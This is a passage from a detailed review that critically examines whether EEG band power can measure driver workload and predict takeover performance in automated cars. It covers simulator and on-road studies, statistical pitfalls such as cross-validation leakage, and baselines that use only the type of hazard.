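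Drivers' grip on the wheel could be a simpler explanation. Participants had to press the switch against the steering wheel, which someone who is steering already grips firmly. A looser grip at Level 2 could slow responses by some milliseconds without any change in mental state.

The slowing was much smaller in the first study, at 11 milliseconds, and its significance depended on the analysis (p = .038 in the sponsor's report, p = .10 in the heart-rate paper). Vasta and Biondi (2025) combined 41 studies of partial automation, with 1,482 participants in total, and found no significant difference in mental workload.

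### Do the markers respond at all?

A null result means little if the measure doesn't respond to what the driver does. To test this, the follow-up included three four-minute checks in a parked car. Participants sat with their eyes closed, did the detection response task, and did an auditory N-back task, which requires remembering items heard a few steps earlier in a series. The table compares the results with the average of all the drives, in µV²/Hz.

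| Check | Parked | Driving | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha, eyes closed | 7.09 | 1.74 | < .001 |
| Alpha, detection response task | 2.00 | 1.74 | .23 |
| Theta, N-back task | 2.80 | 3.05 | .18 |

Alpha was four times as strong with the eyes closed, which confirms that the electrode at Pz was recording it properly. But closing the eyes has one of the largest effects on alpha, and a driver who gradually loses interest in the road with their eyes open should show a much smaller change. The second check, which compared sitting in a parked car with driving on a motorway, is closer to that case. Alpha was 15% higher in the parked car, but the difference was not significant.

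The theta check is even weaker. Strayer and colleagues say it confirms that theta is sensitive to the demands of driving, but the difference in theta between driving and the N-back task was not significant, so it cannot confirm that. Even a significant difference would be hard to interpret, because both tasks are demanding and there is no obvious reason for one to produce more theta than the other. A more useful test would have compared the N-back task with sitting idle, or added it to some of the drives to see whether theta rose.

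The team also compared theta during driving with theta during the detection response task in the parked car. They report a significant rise during driving (p < .01), but the printed numbers are inconsistent. With averages of 3.05 for driving and 2.00 for the parked car, and the standard errors given, the t-statistic should be about 5.7, but the report gives 2.95. The 2.00 may be a copying error, because the same value is printed for alpha in that condition. If the t-statistic is correct, theta was about 2.5 in the parked car and roughly a fifth higher during driving. That would be reasonable evidence that theta responds to something about driving, although eye and head movements could account for part of the rise.

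The choice of test may have hidden some differences. The report describes the tests as paired, meaning that each person is compared with themselves. Thirty people at two sessions give at most 60 pairs, and so at most 59 degrees of freedom, but the two non-significant results in the table have 70 and 92 degrees of freedom. The team seems to have compared all the parked recordings with all the driving recordings as if they came from different people. Band power varies so much between people that this kind of test can easily miss a change that a paired test would find.

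Comparing the two roads provides a better check than any of these. Alpha was lower on I-80 in both studies, so it can change with a modest difference in driving conditions. The lack of an automation effect on alpha is therefore somewhat informative. The same result for theta is less informative, because theta did not differ between the roads in the follow-up, even though drivers responded more slowly and missed more vibrations in the detection response task on I-80.

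Lohani and colleagues calculated an intraclass correlation for alpha of 0.96 at Level 2 and 0.94 in manual driving, where 1 means that the differences between people stay exactly the same from one visit to the next. This repeatability is excellent, and better than that of heart rate or the detection response task, but it does not show that alpha is sensitive to attention. The correlation would be just as high if alpha reflected only stable differences between people, such as skull thickness.

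### Could the studies have missed a modest change?

The road effect also gives an idea of how small a change in alpha the follow-up could detect. A difference of 0.10 was only just significant, so its standard error must have been about 0.05. Every driver drove in both modes as well as on both roads, so the estimate for automation should be about equally precise. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 standard errors:

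2.8 × 0.05 = 0.14 µV²/Hz, or 8% of the average.

Strayer and colleagues state that the first study had a 95% chance of detecting an effect that explained 0.5% of the variance. For alpha, that corresponds to a change of about 9%.

Both studies should therefore have detected a change far smaller than the 55% rise in alpha that Scanlon and colleagues found in Oldenburg, but they could have missed a change of a few per cent. The precision for theta is harder to judge because the follow-up gives no effect size for it, and the rise in theta in Oldenburg was only 14%.

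These calculations assume that automation affects everyone in much the same way. As in the NASA studies, opposite changes in different drivers could have cancelled out in the average, and the teams did not test for this in their statistical models. They also analysed raw power instead of decibels, which gives people with strong alpha more influence on the result. In the first study, drivers over 42 had higher alpha on average than younger drivers, and their alpha was more than twice as variable.

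### Why no change on the road?

The Utah researchers suggest that real danger keeps drivers engaged. A driver who stops watching a Level 2 car at 75 miles per hour may crash, and one participant said that "you had to keep an eye on the vehicle". This explanation is plausible, but band power results do not differ consistently between simulators and roads. Average power did not change consistently in the NASA simulators either, and Figalová and colleagues found no significant EEG difference between Level 2 and manual driving on their test track, where there was little danger.

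The main concern after the first study was that novelty might explain its results. The follow-up makes this less likely, because drivers showed no more alpha power at Level 2 after weeks of commuting in the same car than they had before. The experiment may still have felt unusual, though, because the drivers wore EEG electrodes.

The presence of a researcher is harder to rule out. People behave better when someone is watching, and these drivers could not pick up a phone. During the weeks at home, Strayer and colleagues filmed the drivers without a researcher in the car. Drivers used the automation more than 70% of the time, and the car had to warn them more often as they gained experience. They also did more things unrelated to driving as the weeks went on, both in manual driving and at Level 2. The videos showed no more fatigue or fidgeting with automation than without it. In questionnaires,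 however, the drivers reported doing more unrelated things under automation and feeling increasingly comfortable letting their minds wander. The researchers recorded no EEG during those weeks, when a change would have been most likely.

The detection response task may have kept drivers alert as much as the researcher did. Drivers felt a vibration every three to five seconds for 18 of the 20 minutes, which left little time to drift off. Drivers in the NASA studies, who became much sleepier under automation, had to respond only about once every 45 seconds. The Utah drivers also had to have slept at least six hours the night before, while the NASA participants averaged about six.

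The drives may have been too short for fatigue to build up, since each lasted 20 minutes and ended with a break. Their length does not so easily explain the difference from the Oldenburg results, because alpha there was higher with automation throughout the hour, including the first ten minutes. Testing whether the road itself is responsible would require the same people to supervise the same kind of system for the same length of time in a simulator and in traffic, with no second task in either.

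## Mental workload from other tasks and from the takeover request itself

In most of the experiments so far, people had little to do but watch the road. A Level 3 driver may instead play a game or answer e-mail, which creates a different problem from drowsiness. The driver is awake, but the task occupies much of their mental capacity. When the takeover request comes, they have to switch from that task to driving, so their workload can change sharply within a few seconds.

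A driver occupied with another task can look ready to take over. *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), a study for the Department for Transport, tested 97 people in motorway simulators at University College London and Loughborough University. During automated drives of two to four minutes, participants did tasks such as watching a film or playing Tetris on a phone, reading a magazine or solving a puzzle. Phone users often took control quickly because they started driving before they had stopped using the phone. Participants rarely checked their mirrors after the request. Some needed more than ten seconds to take over, the minimum that UN Regulation No. 157 normally allows before the car begins to stop.

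The London participants wore EEG caps, but the published results cover only driving, gaze, pupil size and questionnaires. Band power might not have identified the unready phone users anyway, because researchers take low alpha and high frontal theta as signs of concentration, and playing Tetris also requires concentration.

### Harder decisions, less theta

Q. Guo and colleagues studied how task type and traffic density together affect takeovers at Level 3. According to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education site, complex decision tasks lowered theta and alpha power, lengthened takeover times and reduced the minimum time to collision (how close, in seconds, the car came to hitting something). However, the drivers' accelerations were steadier after these tasks. Takeovers were fastest when drivers had been doing a simple perception task in dense traffic.

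Omnicuris presents the lower theta and alpha as signs of higher cognitive load. This is the usual reading of lower alpha, but most researchers expect theta to rise with load. In *EEG Theta Power Activity Reflects Workload among Army Combat Drivers*, for example, Diaz-Piedra, Sebastián and Di Stasi (2020) had soldiers drive simulated missions and predicted more theta on more difficult terrain. In work that Lohani and colleagues cite, theta fell when the task became easier.

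The use of relative power could explain this result. Suppose theta and alpha each make up 20 of 100 units of total power during a simple task, and all other activity makes up the remaining 60. If the complex task involves more hand movement, and muscle activity raises the 60 units to 75, the total rises to 115. Theta and alpha then each fall from 20% to 17.4% of the total, although neither rhythm has changed. It is unclear from the summary whether the team used relative or absolute power, and the summary includes no sample size or band-power values.

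Fewer blinks could also have lowered theta power during the decision tasks, since people tend to blink less while they study a screen closely, and blinks add power at the low end of the theta band. If the team compared the decision tasks with the simple perception task, theta may have been high during the perception task because drivers were bored and had to force themselves to continue. Lower theta during the decision tasks would then reflect more interest, not less effort.

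Whatever the cause, this result is a problem for the theta-alpha ratio (frontal theta divided by parietal alpha). If both bands fall by 20%, the ratio stays the same, so a monitor that relied on it could detect no extra workload in the drivers who took longest to regain control.

In *Can EEG Measurements be Used to Estimate the Performance of Taking over*, Van Miltenburg, Lemmers and colleagues (2022) also varied task difficulty. In their Level 3 simulator, 23 people drove through a city in an automated car, either with no other task or while playing an easier or harder version of the computer game Snake. At intervals the car requested a takeover because of a stalled vehicle, and the driver had to brake if it was in their lane. Drivers began braking after 1.18 seconds on average with no game, 1.34 seconds with the easier game and 1.41 seconds with the harder one.

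Before the takeover requests, alpha and beta power differed between playing a game and not playing, but not between the two games. Theta power differed only between the harder game and no game. The differences were clearest in a 50-second window before the request, and the theta difference was not significant in windows of 70 seconds or more. Power in these three bands was not related to how soon a driver braked.

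All participants went through the conditions in the same order, so boredom or practice may have contributed to the differences. The paper also doesn't mention removing eye or muscle artefacts, which matters because only some of the conditions involved pressing keys. But the overall pattern is common. Ma, Yan and Billington (2024), in *Cognitive load during driving*, note that existing EEG methods can distinguish load from no load, but not one level of load from another. This is a serious limitation for Level 3, where the driver would normally be doing another task and the car would need to measure how absorbing it is.

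### Does a harder task always mean a worse takeover?

*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (2025) finds that more complex non-driving tasks generally lengthen takeover time, but that researchers disagree about how much these tasks affect a takeover. People who know a complex task well may find it easy, and some tasks may keep tired drivers alert.

Traffic and the type of hazard also affect takeovers. *Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover* (2026) describes a Level 3 simulator experiment in which 51 drivers took over faster with 30 vehicles per kilometre than with ten. Q. Guo and colleagues also observed fast takeovers in dense traffic. Drivers may look up more often when other cars are close, or they may feel they have less time.

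*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) compared takeovers prompted by a pedestrian with those prompted by a crash scene in semi-automated driving. Drivers had no other task, held a conversation or did a memory task. The type of hazard had a much larger effect than the task, and pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres. The team measured brain activity with near-infrared light, which tracks blood oxygen, rather than with EEG. Brain activity, heart rate variability and skin conductance varied less consistently with the task.

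### A light that showed the car's reliability

Another approach is to help drivers anticipate a request while they are busy. Figalová, Chuang and colleagues (2022), in *Ambient Light Conveying Reliability Improves Drivers' Takeover Performance without Increasing Mental Workload*, fitted a strip of coloured lights around the windscreen of a Level 3 simulator. They analysed data from 42 people, mostly students, in two groups of 21. Each person completed four automated drives of about ten minutes on a rural road, with ten takeover requests in total. Between requests, they searched a screen in the centre console for one letter Q among 39 Os.

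The car travelled at 100 km/h and repeatedly caught up with vehicles going half as fast. When the car was 100 metres behind a vehicle, that vehicle either accelerated away or braked. If it braked, the car issued a takeover request, and the participant had to overtake manually and then switch the automation back on.

For the control group, the light was green during automated driving and red during manual driving, so it gave no warning of a takeover request. For the other group, it changed from green to yellow, orange and then red as the car became less reliable. Yellow and orange lasted three seconds each and red lasted one second before the request, so these drivers had seven seconds' notice that a request might come.

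The team added 14 false alarms, in which the light changed but no request followed. Eight stopped at yellow, four at orange and two at red. The probability of a request at each stage was therefore:

| Colour reached | Times shown | Followed by a request | Probability of a request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yellow | 24 | 10 | 42% |
| Orange | 16 | 10 | 63% |
| Red | 12 | 10 | 83% |

Most participants said they learned to ignore yellow and respond to orange and red. This was sensible because yellow was a false alarm more than half the time, and orange still gave them four seconds' notice.

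Figalová and colleagues judged the takeovers by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. For each takeover, they divided the standard deviation of jerk by its mean and treated a low value as a sign of calm driving. They compared this measure, self-rated workload and EEG between the groups and over time. The number of people in each analysis can be calculated from the published degrees of freedom.

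| Measure | People analysed | Difference between groups | Change over the session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-rated workload | 32 | p = .57 | Fell (p < .001) |
| Relative frontal theta | 41 | p = .22 | Fell (p = .03) |
| Relative parietal alpha | 41 | p = .62 | Rose (p < .001) |
| Theta-alpha ratio | 41 | p = .22 | Not significant (p = .12) |
| Variability of jerk | 37 | p = .90 | Course differed between groups (p < .001) |

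The claim that the light improved takeovers is based on the last entry in the table. The two groups drove about equally smoothly on average across all ten requests. The control group's driving became more uneven towards the end, while the light group's became more uneven up to the fifth request and smoother again by the tenth. Figalová and colleagues describe the groups as similar in the first half and the light group as better in the second. But with almost no difference overall, an advantage for the light group late in the session implies a disadvantage earlier. Drivers may have needed time to get used to the light.

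The measure divides by the mean jerk, which is close to zero over a manoeuvre that begins and ends at a steady speed because positive and negative values cancel out. This makes the results unstable. Using the absolute value of the jerk would avoid the problem, but the paper does not report whether the team did so. Smooth driving is also only one part of a good takeover. In the experiment by Q. Guo and colleagues, complex decision tasks led to steadier accelerations but smaller safety margins. The ambient-light paper does not report takeover times or how close the drivers came to the vehicle ahead.

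### Equal workload or an insensitive measure?

Figalová and colleagues conclude from the similar questionnaire results and EEG that the light did not increase workload. This is plausible because drivers could see the light without looking away from the search screen, but the experiment could have missed a fairly large increase.

The groups contained different people, and band power varies widely between people. With about 20 people in each group, a comparison has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when that difference is about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. To rule out a moderate effect, the team would have needed a much larger sample or the same people driving with and without the light.

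They also averaged the EEG over each ride, although for most of that time the light was green for both groups. If the false alarms followed the same timing as the real warnings, the changing colours took up

10 × 7 s + 8 × 3 s + 4 × 6 s + 2 × 7 s = 132 s,

or 5.5% of the 40 minutes. Even if theta rose by 20% whenever the light was yellow, orange or red, the average for the session would have risen by only about 1%.

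The search task could also have hidden a difference. Participants worked at their own pace, so anyone who found the light demanding could search more slowly and keep their total workload the same. The team did not analyse how many letters each group found, which would have shown whether this happened.

There is some evidence that the EEG measures were working. Over the four rides, theta fell, alpha rose and participants rated their workload lower, as expected if the task became easier with practice. But boredom or tiredness could also have raised alpha, and because the study used relative power, the rise in alpha may explain part of the fall in theta.

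The theta/alpha ratio showed the change over time less clearly than either band alone. Its change was not significant, although lower theta and higher alpha should both reduce the ratio and so make its change clearer. One likely reason is that the team calculated the ratio from midline electrodes only, but averaged three electrodes for each separate band. Dividing by alpha also makes the ratio very sensitive to small changes in people who have little alpha. If alpha makes up 2% of a person's signal, a change of one percentage point can double the ratio or reduce it by a third. The published group test results for the ratio and for theta are identical (F = 1.56, p = .22), so one of them may be a copying error.

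The results are therefore compatible with equal workload but don't establish it. A third group with a deliberately harder task would have shown whether these measures could detect a known increase in workload.

### Measuring band power around a request

If workload changes mainly in the seconds around a request, it makes sense to analyse those seconds separately. In *Alpha and Theta Power in Repeated Take-over Requests*, Figalová, Delp and colleagues did this with ten drivers and nearly the same set-up, without the reliability light. The method works as follows:

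1. Mark the moment at which the warning sound begins.
2. Cut out the EEG from 3 seconds before that moment to 10 seconds after it. At 500 samples a second, this gives 6,500 samples per electrode.
3. Calculate theta power at Fz and its two neighbours, and alpha power at Pz and its two neighbours.
4. Divide each by the total power between 0.5 and 40 Hz.
5. Repeat for all ten requests and compare the results.

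The researchers expected theta and alpha power to rise over the session as people tired. The overall tests found no significant change in either band. A further analysis found a downward trend in theta and an upward trend in alpha, the same directions as in the larger ambient-light study. The evidence for these trends is weaker than the published p-values of .02 and .005 suggest, because with the nine degrees of freedom that the paper gives, they should be about .047 and .017.

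This analysis compares requests with one another, but it does not show how a request changes the EEG, because each value combines the 3 seconds before the sound with the 10 seconds after it. In those 10 seconds, the driver is looking up, switching off the automation and perhaps already overtaking. To isolate the response, an analyst would calculate power separately for the two periods and express the change in decibels. A shorter window also shows brief changes more clearly. If theta power doubles for one second, it rises by 3 dB in that second but by only 0.3 dB over the full 13. However, the shorter window makes the estimates less precise, since a one-second segment gives only one value per hertz, and ten requests are too few to average out much of the noise.

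A clear rise in theta after a takeover request would not necessarily mean a higher workload, because surprise also raises theta briefly. Part of this rise comes from the brain's ordinary reaction to a sound, a negative wave after about 100 milliseconds and a positive one after about 200. These two peaks resemble one cycle of a 5 Hz wave, so they appear as theta in a Fourier transform. The analyst can average the voltage over all the requests and subtract that average from each EEG segment, but this removes only the part of the response that is the same every time. A driver who is startled by the first request and expects the tenth will respond differently to each, so some of the response will remain after the subtraction.

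Manual driving produces similar bursts without any takeover request. In *Evaluating Mental Load During Realistic Driving Simulations*, an EEG estimate of workload rose as drivers entered fog, then fell while they were still in it. It also rose briefly whenever a new situation approached. A takeover request nearly always introduces a new situation, so a rise in the seconds that follow may be a poor indicator of how demanding the rest of the takeover is.

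Movement is harder to deal with. A driver who answers a request turns their head, takes the wheel and presses the pedals within a few seconds. Muscle activity and cable movement then add to total power, so relative theta and alpha may fall after the request even if the rhythms do not change. Steering and mental effort also tend to occur together. In *Tracking drivers' minds*, the EEG indicated the lowest load during the parts of a manual drive with little steering, mostly on quiet motorways. That may be correct, because such roads are easy to drive on, but the contribution of movement is difficult to rule out.

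Finally, the driver's gaze moves from a screen in the centre console to the road. The eyeball carries an electric charge, so this movement, which often comes with a blink, produces a large voltage step at the forehead. Independent component analysis can remove much of this signal, but not the brain's response to a different view. Alpha power at the back of the head tends to fall when there is more to look at, so it may drop after a request simply because a road with traffic has replaced a grid of letters.

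False requests would help separate these effects, since they produce the sound and the glance up without the manual driving. *An analysis of physiological responses as indicators of driver takeover readiness* included fake alerts and found that drivers had a lower heart rate and a smaller peak in skin conductance during these than during real takeovers. Mental workload rose during takeovers and was higher in denser traffic. Van Miltenburg and colleagues' recordings could also help, because some of their requests concerned a stalled car in the other lane that the driver could ignore. But they analysed only the EEG from before each request, so their results cannot show how the EEG after these requests differed from the EEG after the others.

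### Using EEG to choose the timing of a request

If a car could measure workload, it might give a busy driver more time or display the warning somewhere else. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) have studied this idea but have not yet built such a system. In *Tailoring Takeover Requests in Autonomous Driving to Mental Workload*, Jungbluth, Rekrut and colleagues tested whether the time available for a takeover affects the theta-alpha ratio. They analysed data from 40 people, who each took over 12 times in a simulator, with 4, 8 or 12 seconds to do so. Until each request, participants did undemanding tasks unrelated to driving.

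The team used a cap with dry electrodes, which need no gel and would suit a car better but give a noisier signal. They calculated the ratio for the five seconds before each request and the five seconds after the driver took control. Because the values were so unstable, they counted how often the ratio was higher after the takeover than before the request, rather than comparing averages. Chance would give 50%.

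| Time to take over | Ratio higher after takeover | p (compared with 50%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 seconds | 68.3% | .0003 |
| 8 seconds | 65.8% | .002 |
| 12 seconds | 60.8% | .02 |
| All | 65.0% | < .001 |

The ratio was higher during manual driving than during an easy task in an automated car in 65% of takeovers. If a car used the ratio to decide which of two recordings came from manual driving, it would therefore be wrong about one time in three. Distinguishing a moderately busy driver from a very busy one should be harder. Movement may also account for some of the 65%, because drivers were steering in all the recordings made after a takeover.

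The percentages fall as the time available increases, as expected if short deadlines are more demanding, but the differences were not significant (p between .25 and .71). With 12 takeovers divided among three deadlines, each person probably contributed only four comparisons per deadline, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

*Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) reports two further experiments at DFKI. The EEG experiment analysed data from 37 people and used the same type of cap, the same three deadlines and 12 takeovers per person. The two papers share several authors and may well draw on the same sessions, so they should not count as independent evidence.

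This time the team compared average ratios and found no significant effect of the deadline (p = .31), the task before the request (p = .33) or town versus country roads (p = .55). The ratio also did not differ significantly between a fully manual drive and driving after a takeover (p = .51). Participants' NASA-TLX ratings, however, did differ significantly with the deadline (p = .023) and the surroundings (p < .001). They noticed a difference in workload that did not show up in the ratio, which is more direct evidence that the ratio is insensitive to workload than anything in the ambient-light study.

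A few extreme ratios at one of the deadlines may explain this result, and dry electrodes make such values more likely. A comparison of three deadlines normally has two degrees of freedom, but a standard correction reduced that number to 1.01, almost the minimum of 1. The correction lowers the number when some conditions vary much more than others, which a few extreme ratios could cause. The team's separate check for unequal variation found no problem, so this explanation is uncertain.

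The other experiment, which did not record EEG, compared warnings in the driver's line of sight with warnings on a tablet beside the steering wheel, in hazardous situations that gave drivers seven seconds to react. The 29 drivers missed three warnings in their line of sight and 15 on the tablet. This difference is large enough that a designer could act on it without EEG data.

Based on both experiments, Gomaa and colleagues propose rules for adapting takeover requests, such as longer deadlines and warnings in the driver's line of sight for non-hazardous takeovers in complex surroundings. For hazards in simple surroundings, they suggest a shorter deadline and the lower display. The choice of the lower display is hard to reconcile with their results, because drivers in simple surroundings responded about 0.75 seconds faster to warnings in their line of sight, with missed warnings counted as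 seven-second responses.

Neither DFKI paper used a driver's EEG to change the timing or form of a request. The researchers set the deadlines in advance and analysed the recordings afterwards, so there is no evidence yet that adapting requests to EEG workload improves takeovers. In *How task demands influence driver behaviour*, Guo, Tan and colleagues (2025), a different team from Q. Guo's, found that short deadlines and tasks with both visual and cognitive demands made takeovers worse. In their review of takeover timing, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) consider adaptive deadlines promising but in need of further study.

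To test the idea, researchers would have to base the deadline on the EEG for one group and give a second group the same mixture of deadlines regardless of their EEG. Otherwise, any improvement might simply come from longer deadlines. The deadlines would also have to be realistic. Two of the three that DFKI tested are shorter than the ten seconds that UN Regulation No. 157 normally guarantees. The regulation also requires an immediate request for unexpected events, so a car could adjust the timing only for events it knows about well in advance. For unexpected events, it could adapt only the form of the warning.

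## Predicting takeover performance from EEG recorded before the request

EEG recorded before a takeover request avoids most of the movement that complicates recordings made afterwards, and it is the only EEG a car could use to predict a poor takeover. Van Miltenburg and colleagues found no relation between band power before a request and how soon drivers braked.

Huang and Zhang (2024) report a much more positive result in *EEG-Based Prediction of Driver Takeover Performance*. They gave 72 people in a Level 3 simulator eight takeover requests each, and trained a model to sort the takeovers into three grades of quality. Using EEG alone, the model was right about 84% of the time. The paper doesn't show that this accuracy holds for drivers the model wasn't trained on. If it did, this would be the best evidence yet that band power measures readiness.

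### Eight hazards and a typing task

The participants were 18 to 28 years old. The simulated car drove at 100 km/h along a 95 km road while the participants typed Chinese characters on a tablet to the right of the steering wheel. About ten seconds before a hazard, the car sounded a tone and displayed a request in red text, and the driver pressed a button to switch to manual control. The hazards were a broken-down vehicle, roadworks, a pedestrian and a landslide. Each hazard appeared on a straight road and on a sharp bend.

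Three trained raters watched videos of the takeovers and scored them from 1 (best) to 10. Huang and Zhang classed scores of 1 to 3 as high quality, 4 to 6 as medium and 7 to 10 as low. After excluding three people because of technical faults, they had 513 takeovers, of which 199 were high quality, 206 medium and 108 low. A video rating covers more than reaction time, since a driver who reacts quickly but swerves gets a bad score. The ratings are also subjective, and Huang and Zhang do not report how closely the raters agreed.

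The prediction worked as follows:

1. Take the EEG from the 20 seconds before the request at 30 electrodes, and remove eye and muscle artefacts with independent component analysis.
2. Cut it into slices of three seconds that start one second apart.
3. For each electrode, calculate the amplitude and the power in four bands: delta (1 to 4 Hz), theta, alpha and beta. This gives 30 × 4 × 2 = 240 features.
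4. Add a coarser copy of each feature, with its values sorted into 36 bins, for a total of 480.
5. Keep the 130 features that give the best average accuracy.
6. Train five types of model and compare them.

The best model was LightGBM, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. It averaged 83.5% over 43 runs that differed only in their random starting point. The 84.2% in the abstract comes from the best of those runs. A neural network reached 82.8% and a single decision tree 58.5%. Always guessing "medium", the most common grade, would have scored 40%.

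Of the 15 most useful features, 12 came from beta and three from alpha. None came from theta, although frontal theta is the better supported marker of mental effort. The top two were beta at T8, an electrode above the right ear. Huang and Zhang suggest that beta there reflects the speed of cognitive processing. But T8 also lies over one of the muscles that close the jaw, and that muscle's activity extends into beta. The tablet was on the right, so participants had to turn towards it. The team removed muscle components by hand, which rarely gets rid of all of them. A driver hunched over the tablet might well take over badly, so T8 could predict performance largely through muscle activity rather than brain activity. The ranking also doesn't show whether beta was higher or lower before poor takeovers.

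### When the test data resemble the training data

Huang and Zhang measured accuracy with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into five parts, trained the model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. They do not state whether they divided the data by person, by takeover or by slice, and the interpretation of the 84% depends on which they used.

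Suppose they shuffled the slices. A 20-second window gives 18 of them, all with the same grade, and neighbouring slices share two of their three seconds. Each slice has an 80% chance of landing in the training data. For a slice from the middle of the window, the chance that at least one of its two immediate neighbours is in the training data is

1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%.

The model could then score well by matching near-copies, even if EEG contained no information about readiness. Researchers call this leakage.

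Keeping all the slices from one takeover together would prevent that, but the training data would still contain, on average, about five other takeovers by the same driver. Band power differs greatly between people and is very stable within them, as the Utah motorway studies found for alpha. A model could therefore learn to recognise a driver and predict that driver's usual grade. This might be of some use in a car with one regular owner, but it would not detect when the owner is less ready than usual, which is the point of monitoring.

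To measure how well a model would work for someone new, it must be tested on people whose recordings were not used to train it. The results can differ greatly from those of a test in which the same people appear in both the training and test data. *Driver Distraction Detection in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) tested both ways on recordings from 50 people in a simulator. Although the title refers to conditional automation, the drivers were supervising a Level 2 car. The recordings contain eye movements, heart activity and skin conductance but no EEG, and the model had to identify the type of distraction instead of predicting the takeover.

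| What the model had to identify | Accuracy, same people in training and test | Accuracy, new people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of three types of distraction | 96% | 70% |
| One of ten tasks | 96% | 29% |

The researchers kept overlapping segments together, so near-copies cannot explain much of the drop. But each person did each task only once, in a single recording of a minute or two, and segments from that recording were in both the training and the test data. The model could therefore get the task right by identifying the recording, perhaps from how the eye tracker sat that time. This no longer worked with new people, and accuracy on the ten tasks fell to 29%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

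The drop for EEG and takeover quality might be smaller or larger, but the example shows that a model can score above 80% even if it has learned little about the driver's state.

Huang and Zhang tried nine window lengths from 5 to 60 seconds and kept the most accurate one, then chose the number of features the same way. They don't mention holding back a separate set of drivers for a final test, so the reported accuracy is probably too high, as with Zhang and colleagues' passive-fatigue threshold.

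The significance test comparing window lengths treats repeated runs on the same takeovers as new evidence. It has 8 and 1,926 degrees of freedom, which implies 1,935 accuracy values, exactly 9 window lengths × 43 random starts × 5 (either the models or the folds). With enough runs, almost any difference becomes significant, so p < .001 here is not evidence that 20 seconds would be the best window for other drivers.

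### An example with 80% good takeovers

Accuracy is also misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. If 80 of 100 takeovers are good and 20 are poor, a model that always predicts "good" is 80% accurate but identifies none of the poor ones.

An EEG model that catches 12 of the 20 poor takeovers and wrongly flags 16 of the 80 good ones would be right in 12 + 64 = 76 cases. The constant guess is right in 80, but the EEG model would be more useful. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the proportion of poor takeovers caught and the proportion of good ones left unflagged. It is (60% + 80%)/2 = 70% for the EEG model and (0% + 100%)/2 = 50% for the constant guess.

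But 50% is too low a baseline, because the traffic situation alone may predict much of the variation in takeover performance. Suppose half of the takeovers involved a pedestrian, including 15 of the 20 poor ones. A rule that predicts "poor" for every takeover involving a pedestrian would correctly flag 15 poor takeovers and wrongly flag 35 good ones.

| Rule | Poor takeovers caught | Good takeovers passed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
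| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "good" | 0 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 80% | 50% |
| EEG model | 12 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 76% | 70% |
| "Poor" for every pedestrian | 15 of 20 | 45 of 80 | 60% | 66% |

The EEG model was only four points better than a rule that uses no information about the driver, although it was 20 points better than chance. With 20 poor takeovers, the four-point gap could easily be luck.

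Huang and Zhang's data are close to this example, with 79% of takeovers acceptable if the high and medium grades are counted together. The model did worst on the low grade, where it identified 68.9%, or about 74 of the 108 poor takeovers. A warning system using it would have missed the other 34.

### How much depends on the hazard?

The comparison with a rule based on traffic matters because hazards differ so much. Azimi and colleagues give the clearest evidence of this in *When Context Dominates*, where each of 38 drivers faced both the pedestrian and the crash scene under all three conditions (no other task, conversation and memory task). The study recorded near-infrared brain measurements, skin conductance and heart rate variability, but not EEG.

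Drivers with no other task took about 15.1 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and 6.5 seconds less (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.9) to deal with the crash scene. The manoeuvre was 0.4 seconds shorter with conversation and 0.1 seconds longer with the memory task, but neither difference was significant.

Azimi and colleagues do not report how much of the variation each factor explained, but their statistics allow an estimate. Averaged over the three conditions, the difference between hazards is about 6.5 seconds with a standard error of about 0.7, so t ≈ 9. With about 176 degrees of freedom, the share of the variation is

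t² / (t² + df) ≈ 81 / (81 + 176) ≈ 0.32.

The type of hazard explains roughly a third of the variation remaining after accounting for stable differences between drivers, while the task explains less than 1%.

But these figures exaggerate the contrast. The measured time runs from the driver's first use of the pedals or wheel until the hazard is cleared, so it leaves out the delay between the request and that first action, where a distracting task would be most likely to show. The pedestrian walked through the scene before stopping in the road, so some of the extra time may have come from the pedestrian's movement and not from the driver. The pedestrian also consistently came earlier in the session than the crash scene, so practice may have helped drivers with the crash. The tasks did have some effect on driving. During conversation, for example, speed variability differed more between the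 two hazards.

Azimi and colleagues hypothesized that drivers' bodily signals would be associated with takeover performance, but their results only compare the signals between conditions, so how much of that performance the signals explain is unknown. Some of the differences were the opposite of what would be expected. During the memory task, drivers had fewer skin conductance responses than with no task, and they rated mental demand lower. The researchers suggest that watching an automated car with nothing else to do is itself demanding, or that participants neglected the memory task to watch the road. In either case, a monitor that assumed a second task raises arousal would have misjudged these drivers. The researchers recommend combining several sensors, which is a reasonable research aim, but they did not test whether the combination predicts takeover performance any better.

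This affects how to interpret the 84% accuracy. EEG from before the request cannot contain information about a hazard the driver doesn't know about. If raters gave worse scores for some hazards than for others, a model that used only EEG should have had limited accuracy, unless the EEG indirectly indicated which hazard was coming. It could have done so if the order was fixed, and Huang and Zhang describe one long road with eight events without mentioning that they varied the order. Alpha power tends to rise over an hour in a simulator, so the model could have used band power to estimate the time elapsed and therefore which event was next. On the bends, drivers may also have been leaning or bracing before the request, which could have been another clue. A model given only the hazard and the shape of the road would show how accurately such clues alone can predict performance, but the paper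 doesn't include one.

The same comparison is missing from newer work without EEG. Sheem, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *MUST*, predicted whether takeovers would be fast, normal or slow from a smartwatch, vehicle data, a questionnaire and scenario information. With 29 drivers in the main experiment, they reached 91.4% accuracy. They based the cut-offs on quartiles, so always guessing "normal" should give about 50%. But the average takeover time for each of the 13 hazards ranged from 1.41 to 3.02 seconds. If the spreads reported with these averages are standard deviations, the hazard alone accounts for nearly two thirds of the variation in takeover time.

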